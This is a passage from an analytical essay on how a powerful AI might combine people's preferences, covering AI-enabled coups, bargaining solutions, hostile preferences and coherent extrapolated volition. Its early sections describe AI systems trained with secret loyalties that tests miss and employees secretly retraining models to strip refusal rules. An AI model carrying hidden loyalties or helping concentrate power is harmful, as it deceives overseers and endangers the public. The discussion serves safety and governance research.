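More recent work considers how a small group might use AI to take control of a country or a company, without assuming a single all-powerful system. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI weakens an old safeguard. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to help them, and these helpers could refuse. The authors describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for them:

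- Leaders replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone trains AI systems to have secret loyalties that tests don't reveal.
- A few people have sole access to the most capable systems, which they can use to plan a coup, develop weapons or persuade others.

Even if Ana agreed to average everyone's preferences, a secret loyalty would let her publish an objective that weights everyone equally while her AI serves her, and sole access to powerful capabilities would let her act before the others could respond. The report proposes measures including auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to powerful capabilities, and adopting rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups.

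Some developers have published rules of this sort. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop a coup. It also absolutely prohibits Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate societal, military or economic control. To judge legitimacy, Claude is to consider whether people are gaining power through a process widely recognized as fair, remain accountable, and act openly. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In the September 2025 edition of its Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, it commits to not letting people use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

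These rules reduce the motive to fight by making a captured AI less useful to whoever captures it, without averaging anybody's preferences. In the contest, if a refusal rule cut the value of control to the winner from 100 to 40, each group would spend 7.5 instead of 18.75. The rules require much less agreement than averaging does, since the four groups don't have to compare their utilities or settle their weights. They do have to agree roughly on what counts as illegitimate, which will be hardest in a disputed election or a civil war, when both sides claim to be the lawful government.

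The rules also have the same weakness as a promise to average, because the company that writes them also trains the model and can rewrite them or train another model without them. Telling Claude to refuse even Anthropic protects against an employee who simply asks for help, but not against one who can secretly retrain Claude. Other groups have good reason to rely on such a rule only if outsiders can check how the company trains its models and which versions its staff use.

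## People who want others to be harmed

Even if outsiders could verify that an AI serves everyone, it would be serving some people who want others to suffer. They differ from people like Dennis, who wants to own the world and doesn't care who loses as a result. A large enough fortune might satisfy Dennis, but not someone whose goal is another person's pain.

Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experimental evidence that some people want to harm others. In games such as "money burning" and "Joy of Destruction", some players make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. The article distinguishes this from altruistic punishment, in which people punish someone for breaking a social norm. Burning a stranger's money is much less extreme than wanting to torture him, so we can't infer from these games how many people would use an AI to do great harm. But even a few such people may be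 enough to cause it, depending on how the AI combines their preferences with everyone else's.

### One hostile person in a hundred

Suppose 99 ordinary people share an AI with Felix, who wants them to suffer. The AI could create a heaven or a hell for the 99. It could also give Felix all the resources as a tribute, on condition that he hurts nobody. For the 99, a utility of 0 means a future with nothing good or bad in it.

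| Outcome | Each of the 99 | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven | 1 | 0 |
| Tribute | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hell | −100 | 1 |

Under random selection, Felix has a 1 in 100 chance of winning, and if he wins, he can create hell without anyone's agreement. The draw is therefore worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of the others, so they would all rather have nothing.

More generally, if a share *p* of people are like Felix and hell is *h* times as bad as heaven is good, the draw is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph*, which is negative when *p* is above 1/(1 + *h*). If hell were a million times as bad as heaven is good, about one hostile person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, would be enough to make it negative. Nobody knows *p* or *h*, but a very capable AI could presumably devise torments far worse than any people suffer now.

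Averaging does much better if Felix's preferences are exactly the reverse of everyone else's. On a 0-to-1 scale, heaven is then worth 1 to each of the other 99 people and 0 to Felix, and the values for hell are reversed. Heaven averages 0.99 and hell 0.01, so the AI chooses heaven. Each person like Felix cancels out one ordinary person, so people like him would have to be a majority to get hell.

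### Bargaining and the disagreement point

Designers might prefer bargaining to averaging because bargaining doesn't require measuring everyone's utility on a common scale. A *bargaining problem* consists of all the combinations of utilities that the parties could reach together, and their *disagreement point* (the utilities they get without a deal). A *solution* is a rule that picks one of the combinations.

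Nash's solution, the largest product of gains, follows from four conditions:

- The result is Pareto optimal.
- It doesn't depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utilities.
- It treats the parties alike if their positions are alike.
- It stays the same if some of the rejected combinations become unavailable.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition in 1975. In their solution, each party's maximum gain is the most it could gain while leaving the others no worse off than at the disagreement point. Every party gets the same fraction of its own maximum, and that fraction is as large as possible.

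For example, Ana and Ben have 12 hours of computing time to share. Each hour is worth the same to whoever uses it, Ben can use at most 6, and both get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution gives them 6 hours each, because 6 × 6 = 36 is the largest possible product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ana 8 and Ben 4, two thirds of the most each could use.

Now suppose they toss a coin for control of all 12 hours if they disagree. Ana then expects 6 hours and Ben expects 3, and both solutions give Ana 7.5 and Ben 4.5. Under Nash's solution, Ben has lost an hour and a half even though his preferences and the available time haven't changed.

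### Bargaining in the shadow of a lottery

In 2009, Bostrom suggested a kind of bargaining for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Delegates for each theory negotiate and vote in an imaginary parliament. They must act as if a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance proportional to its votes, although the lottery never takes place. Arbital later adopted this *parliamentary model* for combining people's extrapolated volitions, partly because it lets a minority use its limited influence on what it cares about most.

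In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (coherent extrapolated volition), Thomas Cederborg (2023) showed how this can go wrong. He imagines a tiny number of fanatics who want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. They sincerely believe heretics deserve it, so they aren't bluffing to get a better deal. The delegates vote once, on what kind of AI should take over.

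1. The fanatics' delegates plan to vote for the maximum punishment, since they must act as if even a few votes give it some chance.
2. They would give up that small chance in return for a large chance of a lesser punishment.
3. The heretics' delegates also have to treat the small chance as real. If the maximum is bad enough, they too prefer the lesser punishment.
4. Most delegates on both sides therefore vote for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

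The lesser punishment can still be terrible, because it only has to be better than the lottery. With the numbers in the table, the lottery is worth −0.01 to the 99, so they would rather give Felix the tribute. If hell were a million times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth about −9,999, and they would accept a future worth −9,000. In Cederborg's own example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics agree to this as long as the AI can devise a far worse outcome.

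Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. If 1 per cent of people are trolls who want to create hell, he writes, they can demand that the AI use all resources their way in exchange for doing no harm. He calls this more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from random selection. He also says that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, perhaps including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

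The 99 might not have to give up as much as they would be willing to. If all 100 people bargain with the lottery as the fallback and use Nash's solution, Felix gets about a 3 per cent chance of the tribute, and otherwise the AI creates heaven. His chance is small because his gain is only one of the hundred that the AI multiplies together. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, he gets a 51 per cent chance, because everyone gets the same fraction of their maximum gain.

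But Nash's solution gives enough protection only if hell isn't too bad. Once hell is about 9,800 times as bad as heaven is good, it gives Felix the tribute for certain. If hell is a million times as bad, and the AI could also inflict a punishment worth −10 to each of the 99 and 0.9 to Felix, Nash's solution selects that worse outcome over the tribute. Cederborg's objection therefore applies to more than one kind of bargaining, and Yudkowsky was right to give up the lottery as a starting point.

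### Hostile people in an average

Averaging has no disagreement point for Felix to exploit, but the threat of hell can still affect the result by setting the scale. In the table, Felix's preferences aren't exactly the reverse of the others', because he values the tribute at 0.5. If equal-range normalization sets hell at 0 and heaven at 1 for each of the 99, the tribute is worth about 0.99 to each of them. If the AI chose the tribute over heaven, they would each lose only about 0.01, or 0.98 in total. That is more than the 0.5 Felix would gain, so the AI still chooses heaven.

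If hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, giving up heaven would cost each person only 0.001 on the new scale, and the total would be 0.1. The AI would then choose the tribute, as it does whenever hell is more than 197 times as bad, so this kind of average can fail well before Nash's solution does. Cederborg notes a similar effect in the parliamentary model. If the AI can imagine something bad enough, it treats the heretics as almost indifferent between the lesser punishment and what they actually want.

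The problem comes from normalizing the utilities, not from adding them. If the numbers in the table were on a common scale that allowed direct comparison between people, choosing the tribute would lower the total utility of the 99 by 99 and raise Felix's by 0.5. Designers could also rule out hell before they set the scales. The tribute would then be the worst remaining option for each of the 99 and the best for Felix, so its average would be 0.01 and heaven's would be 0.99. Equal-variance normalization has a similar weakness, though it is milder when hellish outcomes are a tiny share of the options that count.

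Cederborg also argues more generally against any AI that does what a group wants. This argument doesn't depend on bargaining, so it covers averages on any scale. An AI that serves billions of people will adopt preferences about a man called Steve, who will have almost no influence over which ones. Since other designs could give him that influence, Cederborg considers the argument decisive against launching any such AI, at least for people who don't want others to suffer.

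An AI that maximizes average utility could harm one person because many others want it to. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, punishing Steve would lower his utility by 1 and raise everyone else's by 0.02. The other 99 would gain 1.98 in total, so the AI would punish him. If eight billion people wanted to see him punished, each would need to gain only about one eight-billionth as much as he lost.

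Cederborg is right that averaging gives Steve no special protection, but the AI still counts everything he would lose, along with the distress of anyone who cares about him. Most strangers have no wish to hurt him, and many would object to cruelty against anybody. The argument is most worrying for people whom millions hate, such as notorious criminals and members of persecuted minorities. It is an even stronger objection to random selection, because 99 of the 100 possible winners would want Steve to be punished, and none of them would have to weigh his loss against their gain.

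### Leaving out malice

The most direct remedy is to ignore hostile preferences. In his 1977 essay "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so a person's hostile preferences should not count, though the person remains a member of the moral community. An AI that followed this rule would still count Felix's wishes for food and friendship.

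Harsanyi cannot exclude malicious preferences and still satisfy Strong Pareto for people's actual preferences. Suppose Ben would enjoy a cruel picture of Chloe that nobody else will ever know about, and everyone else is indifferent to whether it exists. Strong Pareto requires the AI to prefer that the picture exist. If the AI ignores Ben's malice, it violates this condition, and the aggregation theorem applies only to the preferences that remain after the malicious ones are excluded.

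Someone must also decide which preferences to exclude. Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, raises this problem about another of Harsanyi's exclusions, which ignores preferences that come from rashness or strong excitement and uses those people would have after due reflection and with all relevant information. Heath asks how much reflection is due, and how an observer can know which information is relevant. If Peter has to imagine being Paul, he must first decide whether to be the reasonable Paul or the unreasonable one, and he can judge this only by his own standards. In practice, some people would be deciding what is good for others, and Heath wonders whether this would lead to compulsory visits to the dentist.

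This is a serious objection to extrapolated volition, which relies on the same kind of idealization, but a weaker one to excluding malice. Heath illustrates a right to be irrational with Naboth, a man in the Bible who refused a king's generous offer for his vineyard. The principle Heath quotes in Naboth's defence protects unreasonable choices only if they don't interfere with anyone else's freedom. An AI can refuse to hurt Chloe for Ben's pleasure without telling Ben how to live.

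The designers would still have to recognize malice. Cederborg's fanatics think heretics deserve punishment, much as other people think murderers do, and don't consider themselves sadists. The designers would have to count one belief as malice and the other as justice. Envy is also hard to identify, since someone who wants the rich to have less may be envious or may believe in equality.

Cederborg's own remedy is for the AI to ignore any preference about Steve unless the preference shows concern for his well-being or he would approve of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else the AI serves. The fanatics could no longer threaten heretics with the maximum punishment, so the heretics would have no reason to accept a lesser one.

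The rule could still let the AI restrain a murderer who objects. The AI would ignore other people's wish to see him suffer, but it could act on their wish to stay alive, which is about themselves. The boundary is less clear when Steve plays loud music and his neighbour wants quiet, because that wish is about both of them. People who want to convert Steve by force to save his soul will also say they care about his well-being. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the rule would deal with his thought experiment. Such a reading would plausibly rule out torture, but whether it ruled out forced conversion would depend on how the designers define "about Steve" and "well-being", which would leave them considerable power.

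### Kosoy's two bargains

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has suggested a different disagreement point, in which everybody dies. She considers this natural if an unsafe AI would kill people who failed to build a safe one. No agreement can then give anybody an outcome they consider worse than death.

This removes Felix's main advantage. Suppose everyone's death is worth 0 to Felix and to each of the 99. Hell is worse than death for the 99, so it can no longer be an agreement or a threat. Nash's solution gives Felix a 1 per cent chance of the tribute however bad hell would have been, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives him a 50 per cent chance.

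Steve's position is the reverse of Felix's. Suppose each of the other 99 people values punishing him at 1 and sparing him at 0.9, while he values being spared at 1 and being punished at 0.1, barely better than death. Nash's product is about 0.00003 if they spare him and 0.1 if they punish him, so under Nash's solution he is certain to be punished. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him only a 10 per cent chance of punishment, which leaves everyone with an expected value of 0.91. Kosoy preferred it for this reason, but it also prevents 99 people from outvoting one fanatic.

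She later proposed bargaining twice. In the first bargain, the AI changes each person's utility function so that it evaluates outcomes as if everyone else's experiences were already what that person wants. People who want Steve to suffer therefore gain nothing in this bargain from actually hurting him. The AI then uses each person's true utility function to calculate their utility from the resulting agreement, and these values become the disagreement point for a second bargain.

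In the example, Steve is spared in the first bargain, and this outcome is worth 1 to him and 0.9 to each of the others. The others can't punish him in the second bargain because that would make him worse off than at the new disagreement point. A kind wish, such as a mother's wish for her son to be happy, doesn't count in the first bargain but can be acted on in the second as long as nobody loses.

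This procedure doesn't require anyone to distinguish malice from justice. It still leaves several ways to cause harm or block agreement:

- Someone might want an experience that includes a perfect simulation of Steve in agony. The AI would have to treat the simulation either as part of that person's experience or as Steve himself. Kosoy hopes a better theory of what counts as running another person's mind would exclude such wishes, but she doesn't have one yet.
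- People may claim that a tolerable outcome is worse than death in order to get a better one. Kosoy suggests giving everybody an AI lawyer, which would help people who are bad at bargaining. The lawyers could still lie for their clients, though, and enough lies would leave no agreement that everyone appeared to prefer to death.
- Some people may sincerely prefer everyone's death to any future that contains suffering, and could block every agreement. Kosoy has considered removing such outliers or ignoring more of their preferences. Someone would then have to decide who is an outlier, which is the kind of judgement that the two bargains seemed to avoid.

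The proposal also limits the bargain to people who are alive when the AI starts. Someone could create people of low status and rule over them, and these people would have no say. Kosoy admits this is bad, but says she would still prefer having a good life in a world that allowed it to having an AI turn everyone into paperclips.

### If most people are selfish

Arbital describes a hypothetical "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90 per cent of people are so selfish that they endorse creating artificial people and hurting them, even after learning and reflecting. The people building the AI belong to the other 10 per cent and are horrified.

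Most of the reasons for sharing control fail in this case. Treating the majority fairly would mean treating the artificial people terribly. The builders wouldn't be betraying supporters, because the majority never supported the project. The builders also don't regard the majority's extrapolated wishes as wiser than their own. The minority can't outweigh the majority by caring more, because the majority gains too much from becoming "God-Emperors". Cederborg's rule may not help either, since it protects only the people the AI serves, and the victims don't exist yet.

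Yudkowsky's answer is the contributors' veto and its fallback, which leaves out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. When the AI extrapolates what everyone wants, it removes any worry about the veto, and when it extrapolates what the contributors want, it removes any thought of the fallback. This is meant to stop anyone from using the veto to bargain.

Yudkowsky sees "poetic justice" in the fallback. If a selfish person complains that the builders excluded him without his consent, they can reply that he would have done the same to them. But some people might care about every living human and not at all about artificial people. If the AI counts only living humans as "others", the fallback still includes these people, and the second result may be as bad as the first. The contributors would then have to reject that result and shut the AI down.

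The artificial people's safety therefore depends on who the contributors are. If the contributors are as selfish as everyone else, they will approve the first result. The AI also needs a rule for combining the contributors' own volitions. If it used a parliament that bargained as if a lottery would decide, a single fanatic with 1 per cent of the weight could threaten the other contributors as Felix threatens the 99. So the veto can't replace a better disagreement point. It does have one advantage over giving the contributors control: it lets them stop a future they find horrible without letting them design one for themselves.

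## The case for one well-chosen person

Designers who fear that most people would stay selfish even after reflection could go further than giving the AI's builders a veto. They could stop consulting most people and look for one person who is kind. Suppose they settle on Ana. The argument for giving the AI her preferences alone runs like this:

- Ana already cares about other people, so a future that is bad for them is bad by her standards too.
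- If she knew more and had longer to think, she would still care about them, and perhaps about more of them.
- An AI can learn and check one person's wishes more easily than those of billions.
- An AI that follows Ana's extrapolated volition would therefore serve everyone well.

If the chosen person is kind, an AI that follows only that person's preferences can make the same choice as one that averages everyone's. Suppose the numbers in the example with the compromise M measure only how each option affects each person's own life. Suppose also that Ana gives a gain to Ben or Chloe half the weight of the same gain to herself. Option A is still worth 1 to her, but M is worth 0.7 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.4, so an AI that follows Ana alone chooses M. It would choose M whenever she gave each of the others more than about a fifth of the weight she gives herself.

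Ana might care about Ben's welfare without caring much about what he wants. If she thinks a strict religious upbringing is good for children, Ben's children may get one over his objections. The argument for choosing Ana is about results, so it sets aside the complaint that nobody deserves a larger vote. That complaint might not be decisive if her control would be much better for everyone.

### What is easier with one mind

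*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a 2011 LessWrong post about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), gives practical reasons for consulting a small group instead of everyone. The post rejects using a single person, who might be a psychopath, but its practical reasons apply to one person as well. An AI may need a detailed scan of every brain whose wishes it extrapolates. Engineers who could scan one brain might not be able to afford seven billion scans, and some people would refuse. If the AI then shut itself down because people's wishes didn't cohere, the world would have gone through a huge upheaval for nothing, and people might not agree to a second attempt. A harder project also takes longer, which gives unscrupulous programmers more time to finish first.

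These are reasons to consult few people, but not to choose them for their merit. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might predict a whole population more reliably than any one member of it. It could be 99 per cent sure that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with something, without knowing what a particular person would say. Suppose it gives each person an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, and the answers are independent. It can then be only 80 per cent sure that Ana would agree, but 99 per cent sure that the share who agree in a random sample of about 2,650 people lies within two points of 80. Using a sample of that size would avoid most of the work of scanning everyone, and nobody would have to judge who was wise. The calculation fails if everyone's answer depends on the same unresolved argument, because the answers may then change together.

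The case for one user is stronger as a starting point for research. If researchers can't make an AI serve one user, they are unlikely to make one serve several together. A single user can also tell them when the AI has misunderstood her, whereas nobody can do this for humanity as a whole. But even if her corrections show that the AI follows her preferences, they don't show whether following them would make the world better.

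Serving even one person well takes more than obedience. If Ana gives an order while drunk that she would regret the next day, the AI has to decide whether to follow the order or what she would want when sober. It can also change what she wants by how it phrases a question, so it needs some standard for which changes in herself she would accept. Serving one person therefore still involves most of the difficulties of extrapolated volition. And since Yudkowsky wants people extrapolated as they would grow up together, the AI would have to model others too, even if it served only Ana.

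Getting an AI to serve one user may also put the wrong person in charge. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a 2026 LessWrong post, expects that if researchers learn to control powerful AI, it will probably follow instructions, and that human rivalry will leave someone fairly power-hungry giving the instructions. That person would have got there by competing rather than by being chosen for their kindness. The case for choosing one person would then depend on reflection improving people who are not especially kind to begin with.

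### Whether reflection makes people kinder

Yudkowsky gives an example of how extrapolating a person's volition could exclude a harmful wish. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but has made up the justification that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI extrapolates a Fred who no longer hates anyone, that Fred is horrified by his earlier plan, so the AI doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. This depends on Fred's wish to be better, and the AI would have no such basis for excluding the murder if Fred were proud of his hatred.

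Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that even a ruthless ruler's extrapolated volition would probably lead to a good future. He thinks the Russian president has done terrible things, but gives several reasons for optimism:

- People reach the top mainly through competence, so powerful people needn't be much crueller than others.
- Rulers who depend on a small group of supporters have to crush rivals and buy loyalty to survive. With an AI protecting him, Putin would no longer need to.
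- He has friends, and presumably people he loves and wants to see flourish.
- A ruler who hated Bob might torture Bob for ever, but would be very unlikely to create trillions of copies of Bob to torture.
- Beings created only as tools probably wouldn't suffer. The most efficient source of meat would be muscle cells growing by themselves, not a conscious cow.

Habryka is at least 90 per cent confident about Putin. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on the post, would prefer human extinction to Putin controlling such an AI. Ruthenis thinks many people enjoy having power over others, and some enjoy terrorizing them. A religious zealot who wants sinners in hell because he believes God requires it might change his mind if he lost his faith. But he might also have come to see hell as part of a just world, and could still want sinners there after losing his faith.

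Other commenters doubt that a ruler's cruelty would end when he no longer needed it. Years of suppressing rivals may have taught him to value ruthlessness for its own sake. One points out that Stalin and North Korea's Kim dynasty became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared. This is some evidence against Habryka's view, although those rulers could still fear a coup, and nobody extrapolated their volitions. The commenter on the 2026 reply looked instead at hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure. About half seemed to have ruled fairly well, while nobles had controlled the others. Another commenter distrusts the claim about nobles, since people have obvious reasons to say that a bad king was misled by his advisers.

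Reflection can also protect a bad wish. Suppose a ruler wants above all for Bob to suffer, and realizes that Bob would suffer less if the ruler stopped hating him. The ruler then has a reason to reflect in a way that preserves his hatred. Habryka replies that such hatred looks like a compulsion that few people would endorse after careful thought. He may be right about most people, but his reply assumes that they would let themselves think carefully.

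*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* makes a similar point about the order of events, with Hitler as the example. He might see that he had blamed Jews for things they hadn't caused if he first learned enough economics, sociology and psychology, but if he first gained the power to change his own mind, he might fix his Nazi beliefs so that no later discovery could alter them. A commenter answers that the AI should consider both orders and act only where they lead to the same wishes. That would keep the AI from acting on the worse version, but would leave the AI without guidance on the questions where choosing Hitler mattered most.

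Some rulers might never examine their values. Habryka thinks Putin would want to become more intelligent and would be unlikely to stay the same over centuries. But Putin could become much better at getting what he wants without asking whether he should want it. Indifference may be the most common problem. Even a ruler who isn't cruel could let animals, or some group of people, suffer whenever preventing it is inconvenient, because he doesn't care about them. Learning more about their pain wouldn't necessarily change that.

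Nobody can settle this by calculation, partly because extrapolated volition has no precise definition. One guess, in the 2026 reply, is that between 5 and 50 per cent of people would still value other people's suffering once they were all-powerful and perfectly secure. The commenter who looked at hereditary rulers guesses that sadism outweighs empathy in about 1 per cent of people, and in perhaps 10 per cent of those who reach great power. Another commenter estimates that under 5 per cent want suffering on a vast scale, as distinct from revenge on a few enemies.

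Choosing a candidate at random may be worse than an empty future even if few candidates would create a terrible one. Suppose a share *p* of candidates would create a terrible future that is *h* times as bad as a good future is good. By the same calculation as for Felix, who wanted 99 people to suffer, a random candidate is better than an empty future only if *h* is below (1 − *p*)/*p*. That limit is 99 if *p* is 1 per cent, 9 if it is 10 per cent, and 1 if it is 50 per cent. Habryka and his critics may therefore disagree as much about how bad the worst futures would be as about how likely they are. One critic thinks that torturing a single person for as long as physically possible would be worse than an empty future.

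A careful choice can lower *p*. Suppose 10 per cent of candidates are dangerous, and designers have a test that passes 95 per cent of the good candidates and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. About 1.2 per cent of those who pass are then dangerous. But dangerous candidates have an incentive to act kindly during the test, and if half of them pass, the figure rises to 5.5 per cent. The test would also have to predict how people behave with complete power, which almost nobody has had.

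Habryka's conclusion gives only limited support to choosing one person, because he compares Putin's volition with an empty universe or one run on inhuman values, not with an average of everyone's preferences. He also considers broad representation important, partly because people would otherwise race to seize control.

### If reflection leads people apart

Even kind people may want very different futures. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the claim that they would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He doubts it because moral views that agree about everyday life can disagree about extreme cases. Almost everyone thinks giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But a classical utilitarian, who counts both pleasure and pain, might want to fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about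 preventing suffering, might want it empty. The two may have similar brains, educations and friends. A powerful AI could bring about the extreme cases where they disagree.

Carlsmith borrows this reasoning from arguments about why an AI's values might end up far from ours. Evidence can correct a false belief, but it doesn't correct values in the same way. Two people can each remove every inconsistency from what they want and still want different things. Taken to its limit, this suggests that Ana shouldn't trust even the person she'll be tomorrow with such power, since a book or a love affair might slightly change what she wants. Carlsmith doesn't go that far, and thinks very many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. His argument gives reason to doubt that people's values would converge, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't.

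If everyone's reflective preferences converge, an AI that follows one person's preferences does the same as one that averages everyone's, so choosing one person saves effort but doesn't improve the result. If they diverge, the result depends on whom the designers choose. Preferences converge in this sense only if people rank the same futures in the same order. Two egoists have the same kind of values, but their preferences diverge because each wants everything for themselves.

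A supporter of selection can answer that good people might converge on the same values while others don't, so the designers would only need to pick somebody good. But the designers would have to use their own values to judge who is good, and a classical utilitarian might reject a kind candidate who turned out to be a negative utilitarian. A questioner suggested to Yudkowsky that one rare person might have a better vision of the future than everybody else, and that most people might come to share it once they were wiser. He replied that extrapolation is supposed to find whatever people would come to share. If people would come to share Ana's vision, the AI can find it by extrapolating everyone's volitions. If they would reject it even after reflection, their own values give them no reason to put her in charge.

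People whose values never converge may still gain a lot from a compromise. Suppose the two utilitarians rate three futures like this:

| Future | Classical utilitarian | Negative utilitarian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much bliss as possible, with some suffering | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No conscious life | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Happy lives with almost no suffering | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An AI that serves either person alone leaves the other with nothing, while an averaging AI gives each of them nine tenths of what they want. This is possible because one cares mostly about how much happiness exists and the other only about suffering. Carlsmith also imagines utilitarians who each want to fill the universe with a slightly different kind of pleasure and see no value in the other kinds. If two of them split the universe, and each values a share in proportion to its size, each half is worth 0.5 to the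 person who gets it. Splitting then creates no more total value than giving one of them the whole universe, though it still avoids staking everything on one person.

### How much error averaging removes

The case for using one person's preferences is stronger if most people judge badly. But averaging may remove many of their errors, as Hibbard expects, the way a low-pass filter removes rapid fluctuations from a signal.

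How well this works depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose each person's rating is the correct figure plus an error that averages zero, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If *n* people's errors are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/*n*, so it shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If every pair of people has errors with a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is:

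ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

The second term shrinks as more people join, but the first doesn't. With σ = 0.2, the average has these standard deviations:

| People | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.066 |
| 8 billion | 0.000002 | 0.063 |

Even with this weak correlation, the first hundred people provide nearly all the benefit, and the other billions hardly improve the average. If everyone makes the same mistake, averaging removes none of it. People who grow up with the same newspapers, schools and prejudices will share many errors, so Hibbard's filter works best on errors caused by carelessness and moods.

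If the correlation between people's errors is 0.1, Ana beats the average of everyone when her typical error is below 0.063, a little under a third of an ordinary person's. If the correlation is 0.5, her error only has to be below 0.14, about 70 per cent of an ordinary person's. The more people share their mistakes, the stronger the case for a single exceptional judge, provided that the designers can find her and don't share the same mistakes themselves.

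All this assumes there is a correct figure for people to get wrong. That makes sense when they are predicting whether a policy will cause a famine, but for taste it makes sense only if the AI is trying to find out what a particular person likes. If Ana rates a park at 0.8 because she enjoys walking and Ben rates it at 0.2 because he doesn't, neither is mistaken, and 0.5 isn't a more accurate measurement of anything. The AI could reduce errors about Ana's own preferences by asking her many times, but her answers will probably share more errors than answers from different people would. Averaging preferences is therefore mainly a way to settle a conflict, and the formula gives no reason to prefer Ana's rating to the average, or the average to hers.

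### Choosing a small group

A group of a hundred people could reduce error almost as well as all humanity, and it also protects against choosing a bad person. Suppose 10 per cent of people would use an AI terribly. If the designers pick one person at random, the risk of giving control to someone like this is 10 per cent. If they pick 11 and let the majority decide, the risk of a dangerous majority is about 0.03 per cent. If 40 per cent of people are dangerous, that risk is about 25 per cent with 11 members and 2 per cent with 101. However, even if only 10 per cent are dangerous, a group of 11 has a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The rule for combining the members' wishes must therefore not give any one member the power to threaten the rest.

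A group may also protect outsiders better than a single person. According to the 2026 reply, kind members will want good things for everyone else, and members who don't care will have little reason to object. Suppose one of 11 members values protecting animals at 0.1 and the others are indifferent. An averaging AI protects the animals if no one loses anything by it, whereas an AI that serves one randomly chosen member has a 10 in 11 chance of having no reason to. But if protecting the animals makes each of the other ten members worse off by more than 0.01, their combined loss outweighs the one member's gain.

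*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* suggests consulting living Nobel Prize winners, perhaps leaving out the Peace Prize. One reason besides practicality is that many people would think of the laureates without any discussion, so they might be easy to agree on. The laureates might also be more likely than most people to grow kinder on reflection. They probably have fewer conflicting goals, which would make it easier for an AI to find wishes that cohere. And they may share refined values, such as joy in understanding the world. An AI that consulted everyone could lose these among more common values and give humanity a pleasant but trivial future.

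A commenter replies that scientists stand out mainly for their intelligence, which extrapolation is already supposed to supply, and that great science isn't good evidence of moral character. The laureates' similarity isn't clearly an advantage either, because if they share blind spots, they will tend to make the same errors, and the AI will mistake their agreement for a clear result. The post admits that they might all be influenced by one person or ideology.

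The post also dismisses fairness too quickly. It argues that leaving people out hardly matters next to the happiness and suffering at stake, and that the laureates could let everyone in later. Yudkowsky had argued that programmers who pick leaders by their own standards of wisdom and kindness are taking over the world by proxy, and that we wouldn't want al-Qaeda to do it. The post answers that al-Qaeda would choose badly and that we can judge laureates to be better than humanity as a whole. But every group of designers will believe this about its own candidates. A commenter suggested using a random sample of people, or volunteers screened for sociopathy. Either would keep most of the practical benefits and leave the designers much less room to choose people like themselves.

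Yudkowsky was open to selection as a fallback. If extrapolating all humankind failed, he would consider extrapolating an idealized human with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of exceptionally nice people. The programmers could use either without putting any living person in charge.

### A separate AI or domain for each person

Designers could instead give everyone their own AI, or their own domain, meaning a share of the world's resources to arrange as they like. If the domains were large enough, Ana could have A, Ben B and Chloe C, so each would get 1 instead of the 0.7 they get from the compromise M. The AI wouldn't need to compare their utilities to decide what happens inside a domain. This should suit people whose wishes are mainly about their own lives, but it can't satisfy Ben if he wants Chloe to live differently.

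The designers would still have to write rules for everybody. If people may do anything with their own computing power, someone could create innocent conscious beings and torture them without harming any neighbours. The designers also have to decide what to do for people who can't yet want the right things for themselves. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult. Parents want that for their child. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's volition might turn it into a far more intelligent infant that never grew up. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might also not want what everyone else would call a rescue.

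Yudkowsky accepts individual volition as a possible final arrangement but not as the starting rule. The programmers would have to decide who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and get both exactly right the first time, because separate individuals couldn't correct the rules later. He concedes that if it is always wrong to affect people without their consent, the collective process he prefers to start with wrongs them. He once held that view but was no longer sure of it.

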